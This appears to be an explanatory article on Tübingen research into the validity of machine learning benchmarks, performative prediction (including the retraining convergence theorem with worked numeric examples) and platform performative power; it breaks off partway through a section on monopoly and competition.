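# Tübingen research on performative prediction, algorithmic collective action and the validity of machine learning benchmarks

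## The research groups, their questions and the basic ideas of benchmarking

Machine learning is the practice of building programs that use examples to make predictions. A lender's program predicts whether an applicant will repay, a music service predicts which song a listener will play to the end, and a language model predicts the next piece of a text. In practice, people respond to predictions and tests. Applicants change their files when they learn how a lender scores them, musicians learn what kinds of songs a music service recommends, and companies prepare their language models for the tests that the public will use to compare them. Textbook theory instead assumes that the examples come from a source that stays the same whatever the program predicts.

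Since 2021, researchers in Tübingen, Germany, have studied these responses. Part of their work examines how predicting people's behaviour changes it, how much power this gives a platform, and what users can achieve by acting together. The rest concerns benchmarks, the shared tests used to rank machine learning models, and is relevant to how far people can trust the published scores of the most capable AI systems.

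### The groups in Tübingen

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt founded the Social Foundations of Computation department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to *Social perspective on computer science at the center of research*, an announcement on the German science news service idw, he came from the University of California, Berkeley, joined part-time in July 2021 and was due to start full-time in January 2022. His Princeton dissertation was on privacy and fairness in the classification of sensitive data. The announcement lists four areas for the department: machine learning in social and economic settings, mathematical models of social behaviour, the formal statement of values and norms, and the validity of statistical methods, together with how scientific communities construct datasets. The work on benchmarks belongs to the last area.

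Celestine Mendler-Dünner helped build up the department as a group leader. She took her doctorate at ETH Zurich in collaboration with IBM Research and spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at Berkeley and two in Hardt's department, according to her ELLIS Institute Tübingen profile. She then joined the ELLIS Institute, a neighbouring centre for machine learning research, where she leads a group called Algorithms and Society. She is still affiliated with the Max Planck Institute.

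Hardt and Mendler-Dünner were working together before either group existed. In 2020, at Berkeley, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt published the paper that began the study of performative prediction, meaning predictions that causally influence the outcomes they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner continued this research in Tübingen. Perdomo and Zrnic finished their doctorates in 2023 and now teach at New York University and Stanford.

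Hardt's home page lists twelve current doctoral students, among them Ricardo Olmedo (who publishes as Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo), Florian Dorner, Guanhua Zhang and André Cruz. Ali Shirali, who worked on benchmarks that change over time, finished in 2025, and Olawale Salaudeen, who worked on retraining image models, was an intern in 2023. Hardt also discloses his corporate ties on the page. He worked for Google from 2015 to 2017, consulted for Google until 2019 and for Twitter until 2021, received research gifts from Twitter, and co-founded a company called grubel in 2026. These ties are relevant because some of the Tübingen papers evaluate the products of Google and its competitors, though his paid work for Google ended before the department existed.

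### How a benchmark works

Take the classification of images. Each example is a pair, a photograph *x* and a label *y* such as "frog" or "truck". A model is a function *f* with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns *x* into a guess *f(x)*. A loss function ℓ(*f(x)*, *y*) puts a price on wrong guesses; the simplest charges 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Training means adjusting the parameters until the average loss over a collection of examples, the training set, is low. What the builder wants, though, is a low loss on new examples. Theory writes this as the risk,

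R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f(X)*, *Y*)],

the expected loss over the whole population of photographs and labels.

Computing the risk would require the whole population, which nobody has. The training loss is a poor substitute, because a program that stored every training photograph with its label would have a training loss of zero and might still fail on every new photograph. Researchers therefore use the holdout method, in which they keep *n* examples out of training as a test set and average the loss over them. Since the test examples had no part in the choice of *f*, their average loss is an unbiased estimate of R(*f*), with a typical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

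A benchmark is a shared task with test data and a metric. A research community uses it to score models, often by the percentage of correct answers, and to rank them by score. As a general rule, the number of test examples needed to tell two models apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between their scores (Hardt, 2026, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*). Detecting a difference of one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 examples, and detecting half a point takes four times as many.

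MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, is large by this standard. A score of 80% has a standard error of about a third of a percentage point if the questions are independent draws. Sampling noise is therefore a small part of what can go wrong with a published score on a benchmark this large.

A developer first pretrains a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning means training that model further on a smaller set of examples, often from a single task.

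Machine learning relies on its tests more than most fields do. Benjamin Recht, who has written a textbook with Hardt, even says in *Benchmarking Culture* that the field "has no foundation beyond evaluation". No formal proof can establish that a function will work on new examples, so researchers convince one another by measuring performance on shared data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the resulting norm that researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it outperforms the best existing one on a relevant benchmark.

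Benchmark results can affect how much interest and funding AI attracts. In 1987 a speech recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes that result as one of the causes of a long decline in interest and funding. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and money and people returned to the field.

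### Validity and Goodhart's law

A score is a fact about one model and one test set. To make more of it, a reader needs two further assumptions.

One is external validity, or how far a result from one dataset or setting holds in others. If model A beats model B on ImageNet and also on photographs from a different source, the comparison has carried over. Such comparisons often fail to carry over. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers from computer vision, language processing, recommender systems and other subfields, and reported that advances often disappeared under closer scrutiny or proved less widely applicable than researchers had hoped.

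The other is construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability that people claim it measures. If the longest answer on a reading test is usually right, a model that has learned to pick it may score 90% and still read badly. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, raise this objection against benchmarks with general names and general claims. They compare ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world but has a last door, marked "Everything Else", that leads outside. They argue that a dataset is finite and comes from a particular place, so it cannot represent "language understanding" in general. They accept that the benchmarks are useful but object to the claim of generality.

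Competition makes both assumptions harder to defend. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, but the same thing can happen whenever people are rewarded for raising a number, because some ways of raising it don't change the quantity it is meant to measure.

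This can happen with test sets even when nobody is dishonest. If 1,000 programs each answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the best one will score about 66, though its true accuracy is still 50%. The holdout guarantee fails because the test examples were used to choose *f*. The same effect can arise when a research community publishes its test set and builds each year on the model that scored highest.

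### The thesis of Hardt's book

Under the rules of classical statistics, researchers should keep the test set locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. More than 15,000 papers have used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and a single paper may involve many evaluations. By the reasoning behind those rules, the results should have been close to worthless. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and argues that they drove progress despite breaking the rules of statistics.

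Hardt argues that benchmarks reliably produced rankings. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with their order on ImageNet, which carries over to many other datasets, including ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible. Accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is the ranking, and that the scores are only the means of getting it.

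Models can keep their ranking even when their scores change on a new test set. If the new test set is harder for every model, or if years of tuning to the old one raised every score by a similar amount, the differences between models stay roughly the same. Goodhart's law damages a ranking only where tuning to the benchmark raises some models' scores more than others. Hardt attributes the stable rankings mainly to the research community's norms and habits, such as the demand that a new model beat the previous best, and much less to statistical method. This explanation was made after the fact, and the community's habits can change.

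Other researchers state a narrower version of the thesis. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) accepts that rankings are robust, but only when all the models train on the same data. It also calls specific accuracy numbers "essentially meaningless", which goes too far. A score on a large fixed test set precisely measures performance on that test set, but it becomes unreliable when someone uses it to judge performance elsewhere.

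The thesis also does not cover every use of benchmarks. A hospital that wants to know whether a program misses one tumour in ten or one in a hundred needs the score, not just a ranking. Stable rankings also do not resolve the criticism by Raji and colleagues, because ten datasets may rank the models in the same order while all measuring something other than the ability named in their titles.

The causal half of the claim, that benchmarks drove progress, is harder to test. Computing also became cheaper during the decade of ImageNet's success, and no machine learning community went without benchmarks to serve as a comparison. Hardt concedes in his essay that the success of benchmarks is "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

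Hardt presented the programme in a 2024 keynote at the machine learning conference ICLR, titled *The emerging science of benchmarks*. A manuscript of the book then appeared online, which the Max Planck Institute lists under 2025. Princeton University Press lists the 376-page hardcover for publication on 6 October 2026. One chapter deals with performativity, because a widely used model changes the data that researchers use to train and test later models.

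### What language models changed

Hardt's good news comes from image classification in the 2010s. He thinks benchmarks are now in crisis for three reasons, each involving the loss of something researchers could count on in the ImageNet years.

In those years the competitors trained on the same training set. Language models train on enormous crawls of the web, so an evaluator neither knows nor controls what a given model's training data contained. It may have included the test questions themselves, which is called data contamination. Even if it did not, one developer may have included far more material resembling the test than another, which Hardt and his co-authors call training on the test task. Hardt's essay compares this to an employer choosing between a weaker student who crammed for the exam and a better one who did not. To find the better student, the employer has to correct for the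 cramming. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

ImageNet was also a single task, whereas a user can ask a language model to attempt almost anything. Benchmark designers have responded by collecting many tasks and merging the results into one ranking. Voting systems also merge rankings, and researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, established long ago that no method of doing this is perfect. The more diverse a benchmark's tasks are, the more sensitive the combined ranking is to changes that ought to be irrelevant. For example, adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can reverse the order of the models at the top.

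The last difficulty is obtaining correct answers. People could label photographs of frogs and trucks, but as models come to match or exceed the people who grade them, researchers increasingly use other language models as judges, and these judges favour their own output. Statistical methods can correct this bias using a small number of trustworthy human labels. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. Hardt calls this problem existential for benchmarking, although Quanta Magazine reports that his overall view is that the tests are broken but can still be repaired.

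Research on all these questions draws on several kinds of evidence, which can establish different things. A theorem shows what must follow from its assumptions, but not whether a real platform or benchmark satisfies them. An experiment on a search engine or a gig platform can measure how real people respond, on one service and over one period. Researchers can isolate a cause by retraining a set of models from scratch on a new dataset, because they can change the data and hold the rest fixed, but the expense limits them to models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Comparisons of released models cover systems that people actually use, but the developers chose the training data and mostly keep it to themselves, so researchers have to infer causes from patterns across many models. Audits of individual test items, answer keys and scoring procedures can prove that a particular published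 number is wrong, though they often can't establish the right one.

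## Mathematical results on predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. If a forecast has enough authority and reach, people buy, sell and invest differently because of it, which changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Morgenstern thought that this difficulty affected predictions about society in general. It doesn't affect predictions about nature, since an eclipse comes at the same time whether or not anyone announces it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) begin their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*, with his objection, which they treat as an early description of performativity.

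A prediction can make the outcome it predicts less likely or more likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a hospital example of each. If a program predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, so the prediction turns out wrong. If a program predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

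### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to the objection in work on prices, and Herbert Simon did so in work on election polls. They accepted that a public forecast changes events and asked whether the forecast could still come true.

Let *p* be a published forecast and *r(p)* the outcome that follows its publication, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if *r(p)* = *p*. Suppose that *r* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Since *r*(0) cannot be below 0 and *r*(1) cannot be above 1, the difference *r(p)* − *p* is at least zero when *p* = 0 and at most zero when *p* = 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal zero for some *p*, and that forecast comes true.

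For example, suppose that a candidate would win 40% of the vote without a poll, and that every percentage point in a published poll brings her another 0.3 points from voters who like to back a winner. If a pollster publishes 40%, the candidate gets 52%. To be accurate, the pollster has to publish 57.1%. That accurate poll also turns a losing candidate into a winner, so a correct public forecast can still do harm.

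The argument fails without continuity. If everyone goes to the beach when the forecast says it will be less than half full, and nobody goes when the forecast says half full or more, then every forecast is wrong. The theorem also shows only that a correct forecast exists, not how to find it.

### A model and the data it produces

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. Its setting differs from the economists' in three ways. A model makes a separate prediction for each person instead of one forecast for a whole economy. People may change their features, the facts the model uses about them, as well as their outcomes. The model also comes from a limited family, such as straight-line formulas, so it may not be able to predict perfectly even if nobody reacts.

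Let θ stand for the model's parameters and *z* for one data point, usually a person's features together with the outcome. The distribution map D assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that appear after its deployment. It is a simplification, because it assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. The expected loss of a model θ on the data that another model φ produces is

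Risk(θ, D(φ)) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(φ).

A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that it produces itself, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)). Perdomo and colleagues use it to define two kinds of good model:

- A performatively stable model has the lowest risk of all models on the data that its own deployment produces.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models, where each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce.

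Without performativity the definitions coincide. With it, a stable model need not be optimal and an optimal model need not be stable.

A developer can easily check whether a model is stable by collecting data after deployment, training the best model for those data, and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never contradict it, even when a better model exists. To check whether a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other model would perform after its own deployment.

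### The retraining theorem

When the data change, companies usually retrain. They deploy a model, collect the new data, fit the best model to them, deploy that one, and repeat. A stable model is a point at which this process stands still. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches such a point under three conditions:

- *The data respond moderately.* The map is ε-sensitive if the Wasserstein distance between D(θ) and D(φ) is at most ε‖θ − φ‖ for every pair of models. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least average distance over which one would have to move the data points of one distribution to turn it into the other.
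- *The loss has a well-defined minimum.* It is γ-strongly convex in the parameters if it curves upwards at least as much as the parabola (γ/2)θ².
- *The loss reacts smoothly to data.* It is β-smooth in the data if moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to the parameters, by at most β.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

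The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. Let *a* be the model that retraining finds on the data that θ produces, and *b* the model it finds on the data that φ produces. The goal is to show that *a* and *b* are closer together than θ and φ are.

Let *s* be the average gradient at *b* on the data of θ. Since *a* minimises the risk on these data, strong convexity implies

*s* · (*b* − *a*) ≥ γ‖*b* − *a*‖².

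In other words, the further *b* is from the minimum, the steeper the slope there. On the data of φ, however, *b* is itself the minimum, so the average gradient there is zero. (If *b* lies on the edge of the permitted parameters, a similar inequality replaces this equation and the argument still works.) The slope *s* therefore comes entirely from the difference between the two datasets. The datasets lie at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of that distance, so *s* is no larger than εβ‖θ − φ‖. Putting the bounds together gives

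γ‖*b* − *a*‖² ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖ · ‖*b* − *a*‖,

and dividing both sides by γ‖*b* − *a*‖ gives

‖*b* − *a*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining shrinks the distance between any two models to at most εβ/γ times what it was. By Banach's fixed point theorem, retraining therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to it.

In a simple example of the theorem, the model is a single number θ with loss (*z* − θ)² + θ². The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second penalises large predictions. The outcome *z* has a fixed variance and a mean of 1 + 0.5θ, so higher predictions raise the average outcome, and ε is 0.5. The gradient of the loss is 4θ − 2*z*, so γ is 4 and β is 2. Each round should therefore shrink the distance to the stable model by a factor of 0.25.

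If the current mean is *m*, the best model for the current data is θ = *m*/2. Retraining therefore replaces θ with 0.5 + 0.25θ. The table starts from 0 and leaves out the variance, which adds the same amount to every risk.

| Model | θ | Mean outcome after deployment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| First retraining | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Second retraining | 0.625 | 1.313 | 0.86 |
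| Third retraining | 0.656 | 1.328 | 0.88 |
| Stable model | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.89 |
| Optimal model | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.80 |

Each round shrinks the distance to 0.667 to a quarter of its previous value, as the theorem predicts. Substituting the mean 1 + 0.5θ into the loss gives a performative risk of (1 − 0.5θ)² + θ², which is lowest at the optimum, θ = 0.4. Retraining overshoots this point in the first round, and each later round makes the result slightly worse. The developer would not notice this from the data, because each new model is the best one for the data that the previous model produced.

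### When an assumption fails

Perdomo and colleagues showed that none of the three conditions can simply be dropped. For each condition, they constructed a case that lacks it and in which retraining never converges.

Retraining can diverge if the data respond too strongly to the model. With the squared loss (*z* − θ)², for which γ/β is 1, and an outcome of 1 + εθ, each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. When ε is 1, θ grows by 1 every round and no stable model exists. When ε is 2, a stable model exists at θ = −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

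If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can fail to converge even when the data respond very weakly to the deployed model. Suppose the loss is proportional to *z*θ, with θ confined to the range from −1 to 1. The best model is then at one of the two ends whenever *z* is not 0. If the outcome *z* has the same sign as the deployed model, the best model for the resulting data is at the end with the opposite sign. Retraining then switches between 1 and −1 forever, although 0 is stable. In ordinary machine learning, strong convexity mostly makes training faster, but here convergence can depend on it.

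A strongly convex loss that has a sharp kink, and so is not smooth, can also make retraining alternate between two values forever. If the map jumps, as in the beach example, no stable forecast exists, so retraining produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

These cases prove that γ/β is the best possible threshold for a general guarantee, but not that retraining fails in every system that exceeds it. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated credit scoring with the records of 18,357 people. The simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default, while their true outcomes stayed the same. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants could change little and diverged when they could change a lot. The researchers also tried repeated gradient descent, which takes one small training step per round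 instead of finding the best model. It converged for small values of ε, even though none of the values they tried met the condition of their theorem for that method. The guarantee was therefore cautious in this simulation, although the researchers had programmed the applicants' reactions themselves.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts. If φ is the model now in use, then

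PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's loss on today's data, and making it small is learning in the usual sense. The bracket is the change in loss caused by the data shifting after deployment, and making it negative is steering. A developer can therefore succeed by predicting people as they are or by changing them so that the model predicts them with lower loss.

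In the worked example, suppose that the stable model, 0.667, is in use. On the data collected under it, the optimal model, 0.4, has a risk of 1.03 and the stable model has a risk of 0.89, so a developer who compares them on these data will reject the optimal model. Deploying the optimal model, however, would lower the mean outcome from 1.33 to 1.2 and thereby reduce the model's risk by 0.23 to 0.80, a reduction that ordinary training does not take into account.

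Retraining ignores how the data respond to the model, and how much it loses by doing so depends on the strength of that response. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model and an optimal model lie at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. Retraining therefore ends close to the optimum when the response is weak. When the response is stronger, the bound can be too wide to help. They also showed that the performative risk can be concave, shaped like a hill instead of a valley, while every condition of the retraining theorem holds.

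Suppose a shop chooses an amount of advertising θ between 0 and 1. Advertising costs θ² and earns 2*z*θ, where demand *z* is 0.75θ. The loss is the cost minus the earnings. At full advertising the shop makes a profit of 0.5. Retraining minimizes the loss with demand held at 0.75, which cuts advertising to 0.75. Demand then falls to 0.5625, and the next round cuts advertising to that level. With further rounds, advertising and profit both approach zero. Here γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.75, so the theorem applies and retraining converges, but to the model with the lowest profit.

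Steering can also lower the loss without bringing predictions closer to the actual probabilities. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. As an illustration, suppose the chance of heads for a certain group is 60%, plus a fifth of the difference between the forecast and 50%. The stable forecast is 62.5%, and the coin then lands heads 62.5% of the time. The forecast with the lowest squared loss is 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. This forecast overstates the chance of heads, but its loss is lower because the overstatement makes the coin less random.

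A low performative risk therefore does not prove that a model benefits people. If the loss counts only prediction errors, a program whose forecasts of death cause deaths may look accurate, while one that helps prevent the readmissions it predicts looks inaccurate. The framework permits other losses, so a hospital could choose one that includes harm to patients. Fybish and Susnjak report that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi rejects simply welcoming performativity as a tool, because modellers' values may then shape the model so much that nobody can believe it. He also rejects simply trying to cancel performativity out, because that may give up real benefits.

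A small firm may have no influence over its data, so it can only learn from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect the ability to steer data with a platform's power over its participants, which they measure as "performative power".

### Deployment and exploration

The retraining theorem assumes the developer sees the whole distribution after each deployment. In practice, the data arrive one person at a time, and the developer must decide when to release an update. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo, Zrnic and Hardt compared two policies in 2020. Under greedy deployment, the developer releases the model after every small update, so every new data point comes from a slightly different distribution. Under lazy deployment, the developer makes many updates on data from the same distribution before releasing the model. Both policies converge to the stable model if ε is below γ/β.

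Greedy and lazy deployment differ in how many deployments and data points they need. To bring the expected squared distance from the stable model down to δ, greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ deployments and as many data points. If the lazy developer collects a number of data points proportional to *k*^α between deployment *k* and the next, lazy deployment needs about 1/δ^(1/α) deployments and 1/δ^((1+α)/α) data points. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner print the exponent for deployments as α, which does not fit their count of data points.) With α = 2 and δ = 0.0001, and leaving constants aside, greedy deployment takes about 10,000 deployments and 10,000 data points, while lazy deployment takes about 100 deployments and a million data points. A bank that needs months to approve each new scoring rule would therefore prefer lazy deployment. Lazy deployment also converges faster when the response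 to the model is strong, while greedy deployment does well when it is weak.

Neither policy searches for the optimal model. To find it, the developer has to deploy models that look bad on current data, because their effects become visible only after deployment. Suppose the developer in the worked example has deployed 0.667, observed a mean outcome of 1.333, and knows only that ε is 0.5 and that the variance never changes. Deploying 0.4 could shift the mean by at most 0.133 in either direction, so its performative risk lies between 0.80 and 1.30. The deployed model has a risk of 0.89, so 0.4 could be better or much worse, and the developer cannot find out which by collecting more data from the deployed model.

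Such calculations can still rule models out. At θ = −1 the mean could not fall below 0.5, so the performative risk would be at least 3.25 and the developer can discard that model without trying it. Meena Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner turned this idea into a search method in 2022. It treats each model as an arm of a slot machine, or bandit, whose payoff the developer learns by deploying the model. Unlike a gambler, the developer sees the full data after each deployment and can evaluate every other model on them, so the only remaining uncertainty about another model is how far the data would shift if it were deployed.

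The method doesn't require convexity, but it can be slow. In the worst case, the average excess risk over *T* deployments shrinks like *T* to the power −1/(*d*+2), where *d* measures the complexity of the problem and can be as large as the number of parameters. If *d* is 10, halving the excess risk takes about 4,000 times as many deployments, which is too many for any company to carry out with a loan model.

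The search takes far fewer deployments if the developer can assume a form for the distribution map. In the worked example, two are enough if the developer assumes that the mean outcome is a linear function of θ. The first two models in the table, 0 and 0.5, produce means of 1 and 1.25, which determine the line and hence the optimum of 0.4. If the true relationship is curved, this answer will be off, and more data from the same two models cannot correct the error.

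### Later versions of the theory

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed. Much of that work replaces the original framework's unrealistic assumptions one at a time.

The original framework for performative prediction assumes that the data depend only on the latest model. This may be reasonable for traffic, which may adjust to new route recommendations within hours, but borrowers may take years to learn how a new scoring rule works. Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj therefore let the new data distribution depend on the previous distribution as well as on the deployed model. A stable point is then a model and a distribution such that the distribution no longer changes while the model is in use, and the model is the best one for that distribution. Retraining still converges to a stable point if the new distribution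 is not too sensitive to changes in the model and the previous distribution.

Suppose that only half of the population in the worked example reacts in each round, while the other half keeps its previous behaviour. The stable model is still 0.667, but it takes longer to reach because each round leaves 62.5% of the remaining distance instead of 25%.

Another assumption is that people react to the model's exact parameters, which they rarely know. Drivers, for example, respond to the recommended route, so two navigation programs that give identical recommendations should cause the same traffic even if their parameters differ. Mofakhami and colleagues let the data distribution depend only on the model's predictions. Convergence then requires the loss to be strongly convex in the predictions rather than in the parameters. This helps with neural networks, whose loss is almost never convex in the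 parameters, because common losses are convex in the predictions. However, the guarantee requires a different and stricter measure of how far the distribution moves, because it does not hold under the Wasserstein distance.

Qiang Li and Hoi-To Wai still let the data depend on the model's parameters but dropped the assumption that the loss is convex. They guarantee only that training reaches a model whose average gradient is small on the data that the model itself induces. This model may be far from the best one even for those data.

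The original framework also has a single deployer. When several banks compete for the same customers, the data depend on all their models. Narang and colleagues found conditions under which simultaneous retraining still reaches an equilibrium, while Piliouras and Yu also found cases in which it becomes chaotic. Other researchers have extended the idea of stability to reinforcement learning, to users who lose trust in inaccurate predictions, and to data feedback loops, in which generative models train on their own output.

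Michael Kim and Perdomo studied a special case, outcome performativity, that gives stronger results. It assumes that a prediction about a person can change that person's outcome, but not their features or anyone else's outcome. A school that predicts whether students will graduate and offers help to those at risk roughly fits this description. For a yes-or-no outcome, the developer needs two probabilities for each kind of student: the chance of graduating after a favourable prediction and the chance after an unfavourable one. From these, the developer can compute the expected loss of each prediction and choose the one with the smaller loss, without deploying the model repeatedly. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that even this example is idealised. A school has a limited budget, so helping one student may leave less help for another.

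### The unknown distribution map

All these results depend on the distribution map, which is rarely known in practice. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that, as far as they are aware, no researcher has recorded a real one by deploying a series of models and collecting the data that each produced. Such a dataset would cover only the deployed models and be useless for any model with a different structure, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical. For loans, the outcomes would also take years to observe. Most experiments therefore start from an ordinary dataset and add an invented response, as Perdomo and colleagues did with credit scores.

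The invented responses are also open to doubt. Many come from strategic classification, a theory in which people change their features whenever a better prediction is worth the money or effort it takes. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt showed in 2021 that conclusions from the standard version are fragile. Stable models can disappear if even a small fraction of people do not act strategically. The standard version also predicts sudden jumps in behaviour that often do not occur. Within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, its assumptions lead to the optimal rules that place the greatest burden on the people being judged. The three researchers proposed adding noise to people's responses in the model, which makes the conclusions more robust.

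One defense of the theory is that developers can retrain without knowing how their model changes the data, because each deployment produces new data to train on. This defense is strong for a navigation service, which can retrain many times a year, but weak for a lender that waits years for defaults. Kehrenberg and colleagues regard full repeated retraining as practical only where samples are easy to obtain, which for them mostly means in simulations.

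The bandit method also works without a map, but it needs a value for ε. Two deployments can give only a lower bound on ε, because some untried pair of models might move the data further. The guarantee depends on an upper bound, which the developer has to assume.

A third option is to fit an approximate map to data from a few deployments. Licong Lin and Zrnic showed that when data are scarce, even a wrong approximation can beat a method with no model of the response. One part of the excess risk shrinks like 1/√*n* with the number of samples *n*, while another part, due to the wrong form of the map, never shrinks. Xue and Sun guard against the second part by choosing the model that does best under the worst map within some distance of the estimate, which the developer has to set.

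Measuring outcome performativity requires evidence of how outcomes differ under different predictions. If a single deterministic program made all past predictions, each kind of student received only one prediction, and the records don't show what would have happened after the other. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed in 2022 that the effect becomes identifiable under certain conditions, for instance if the program's predictions were suitably random and were recorded. Perdomo and colleagues later used the approach to test for performativity in the system Wisconsin uses to predict which students will drop out of high school.

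Many practical questions can be answered without knowing the whole map. A regulator who wants to know whether a search engine can divert customers from a rival needs only the effect of a few specific changes to the ranking, which an experiment can measure.

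## Mathematical results on how platforms and users steer each other

A navigation service with millions of drivers can move traffic from one road to another by changing its recommendations, but a new competitor with a few hundred drivers cannot. How much a company can gain from steering therefore depends on its power over the people whose behaviour it predicts. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed a way to measure that power. Users can also influence platforms, because platforms train their models on users' data. If enough users agree to change their data in the same way, they can change the model, and a related theory can be used to calculate how many users that takes.

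### Performative power

Performative power is how far a platform can change its participants' behaviour or data by changing its algorithm. To calculate it, an investigator chooses a group of *N* participants, a set *F* of changes that the platform could make, the data of interest about each participant, and a distance between possible values of those data. Let *z(u)* be the current data of participant *u*, and *z(u, f)* the data that the same participant would produce if the platform made change *f*. Performative power is then

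*P* = max over *f* in *F* of (1/*N*) Σ E[dist(*z(u)*, *z(u, f)*)],

where the sum runs over all participants. In words, it is the average change per participant under whichever available action changes participants most.

Suppose the data are the minutes a day that each viewer of a video service spends on political videos. If a new recommendation rule makes half the viewers watch ten minutes more and the other half ten minutes less, total viewing stays the same. The formula still gives a change of ten minutes, because it averages the size of each viewer's change, regardless of direction. An investigator could also measure how much a new rule changes the length or subject of the videos people make.

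Competition authorities traditionally begin by deciding which products compete with one another, a step called market definition. This is difficult for a platform that serves viewers, video makers and advertisers at once and charges viewers nothing. A 2019 report by the Stigler Committee described market definition as a possible hurdle to enforcement, and a report for the European Commission in the same year called for less emphasis on it. Measuring performative power requires only the causal effect of an algorithmic change on participants, without a list of competitors, prices or knowledge of the company's goals.

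The investigator still has to choose the participants, the actions and the distance, and a company could dispute each choice in court. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner accept that the legal relevance of the measure depends on these choices. Since *P* is a maximum, the effect of any single action is a lower bound on it. An experiment can therefore show that a platform has a lot of power, but a small effect doesn't rule this out, because another action might have had a larger one.

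One such lower bound comes from the order in which a platform displays content. Suppose small changes to the platform's scores could swap the top two items for every viewer. Performative power is then at least the average effect of the swap on how often viewers choose the item that was on top. This assumes one viewer's choices do not affect another's. If only some of the relevant people use the platform, the bound shrinks in proportion. For example, if a swap diverts 20% of the clicks that reach a shop through a search engine, and half of the shop's visitors arrive that way, the search engine can divert at least 10% of the shop's visitors.

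Performative power also limits what a company can gain by steering. If the company trains the best model on data from any earlier deployment, the performative risk of that model is at most 4*LP* above the lowest possible, where *L* again limits how fast the loss changes with the data. With *L* = 1 and *P* = 0.01, steering could lower the loss by at most 0.04. A small gain from steering does not imply low performative power, since a company may be able to change people a great deal without lowering its loss. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner compare a company without performative power to a price taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price.

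### Monopoly and competition

The three researchers tested whether the measure behaves as economists would expect of a measure of power by applying it to strategic classification, where people spend money or effort to change their features.

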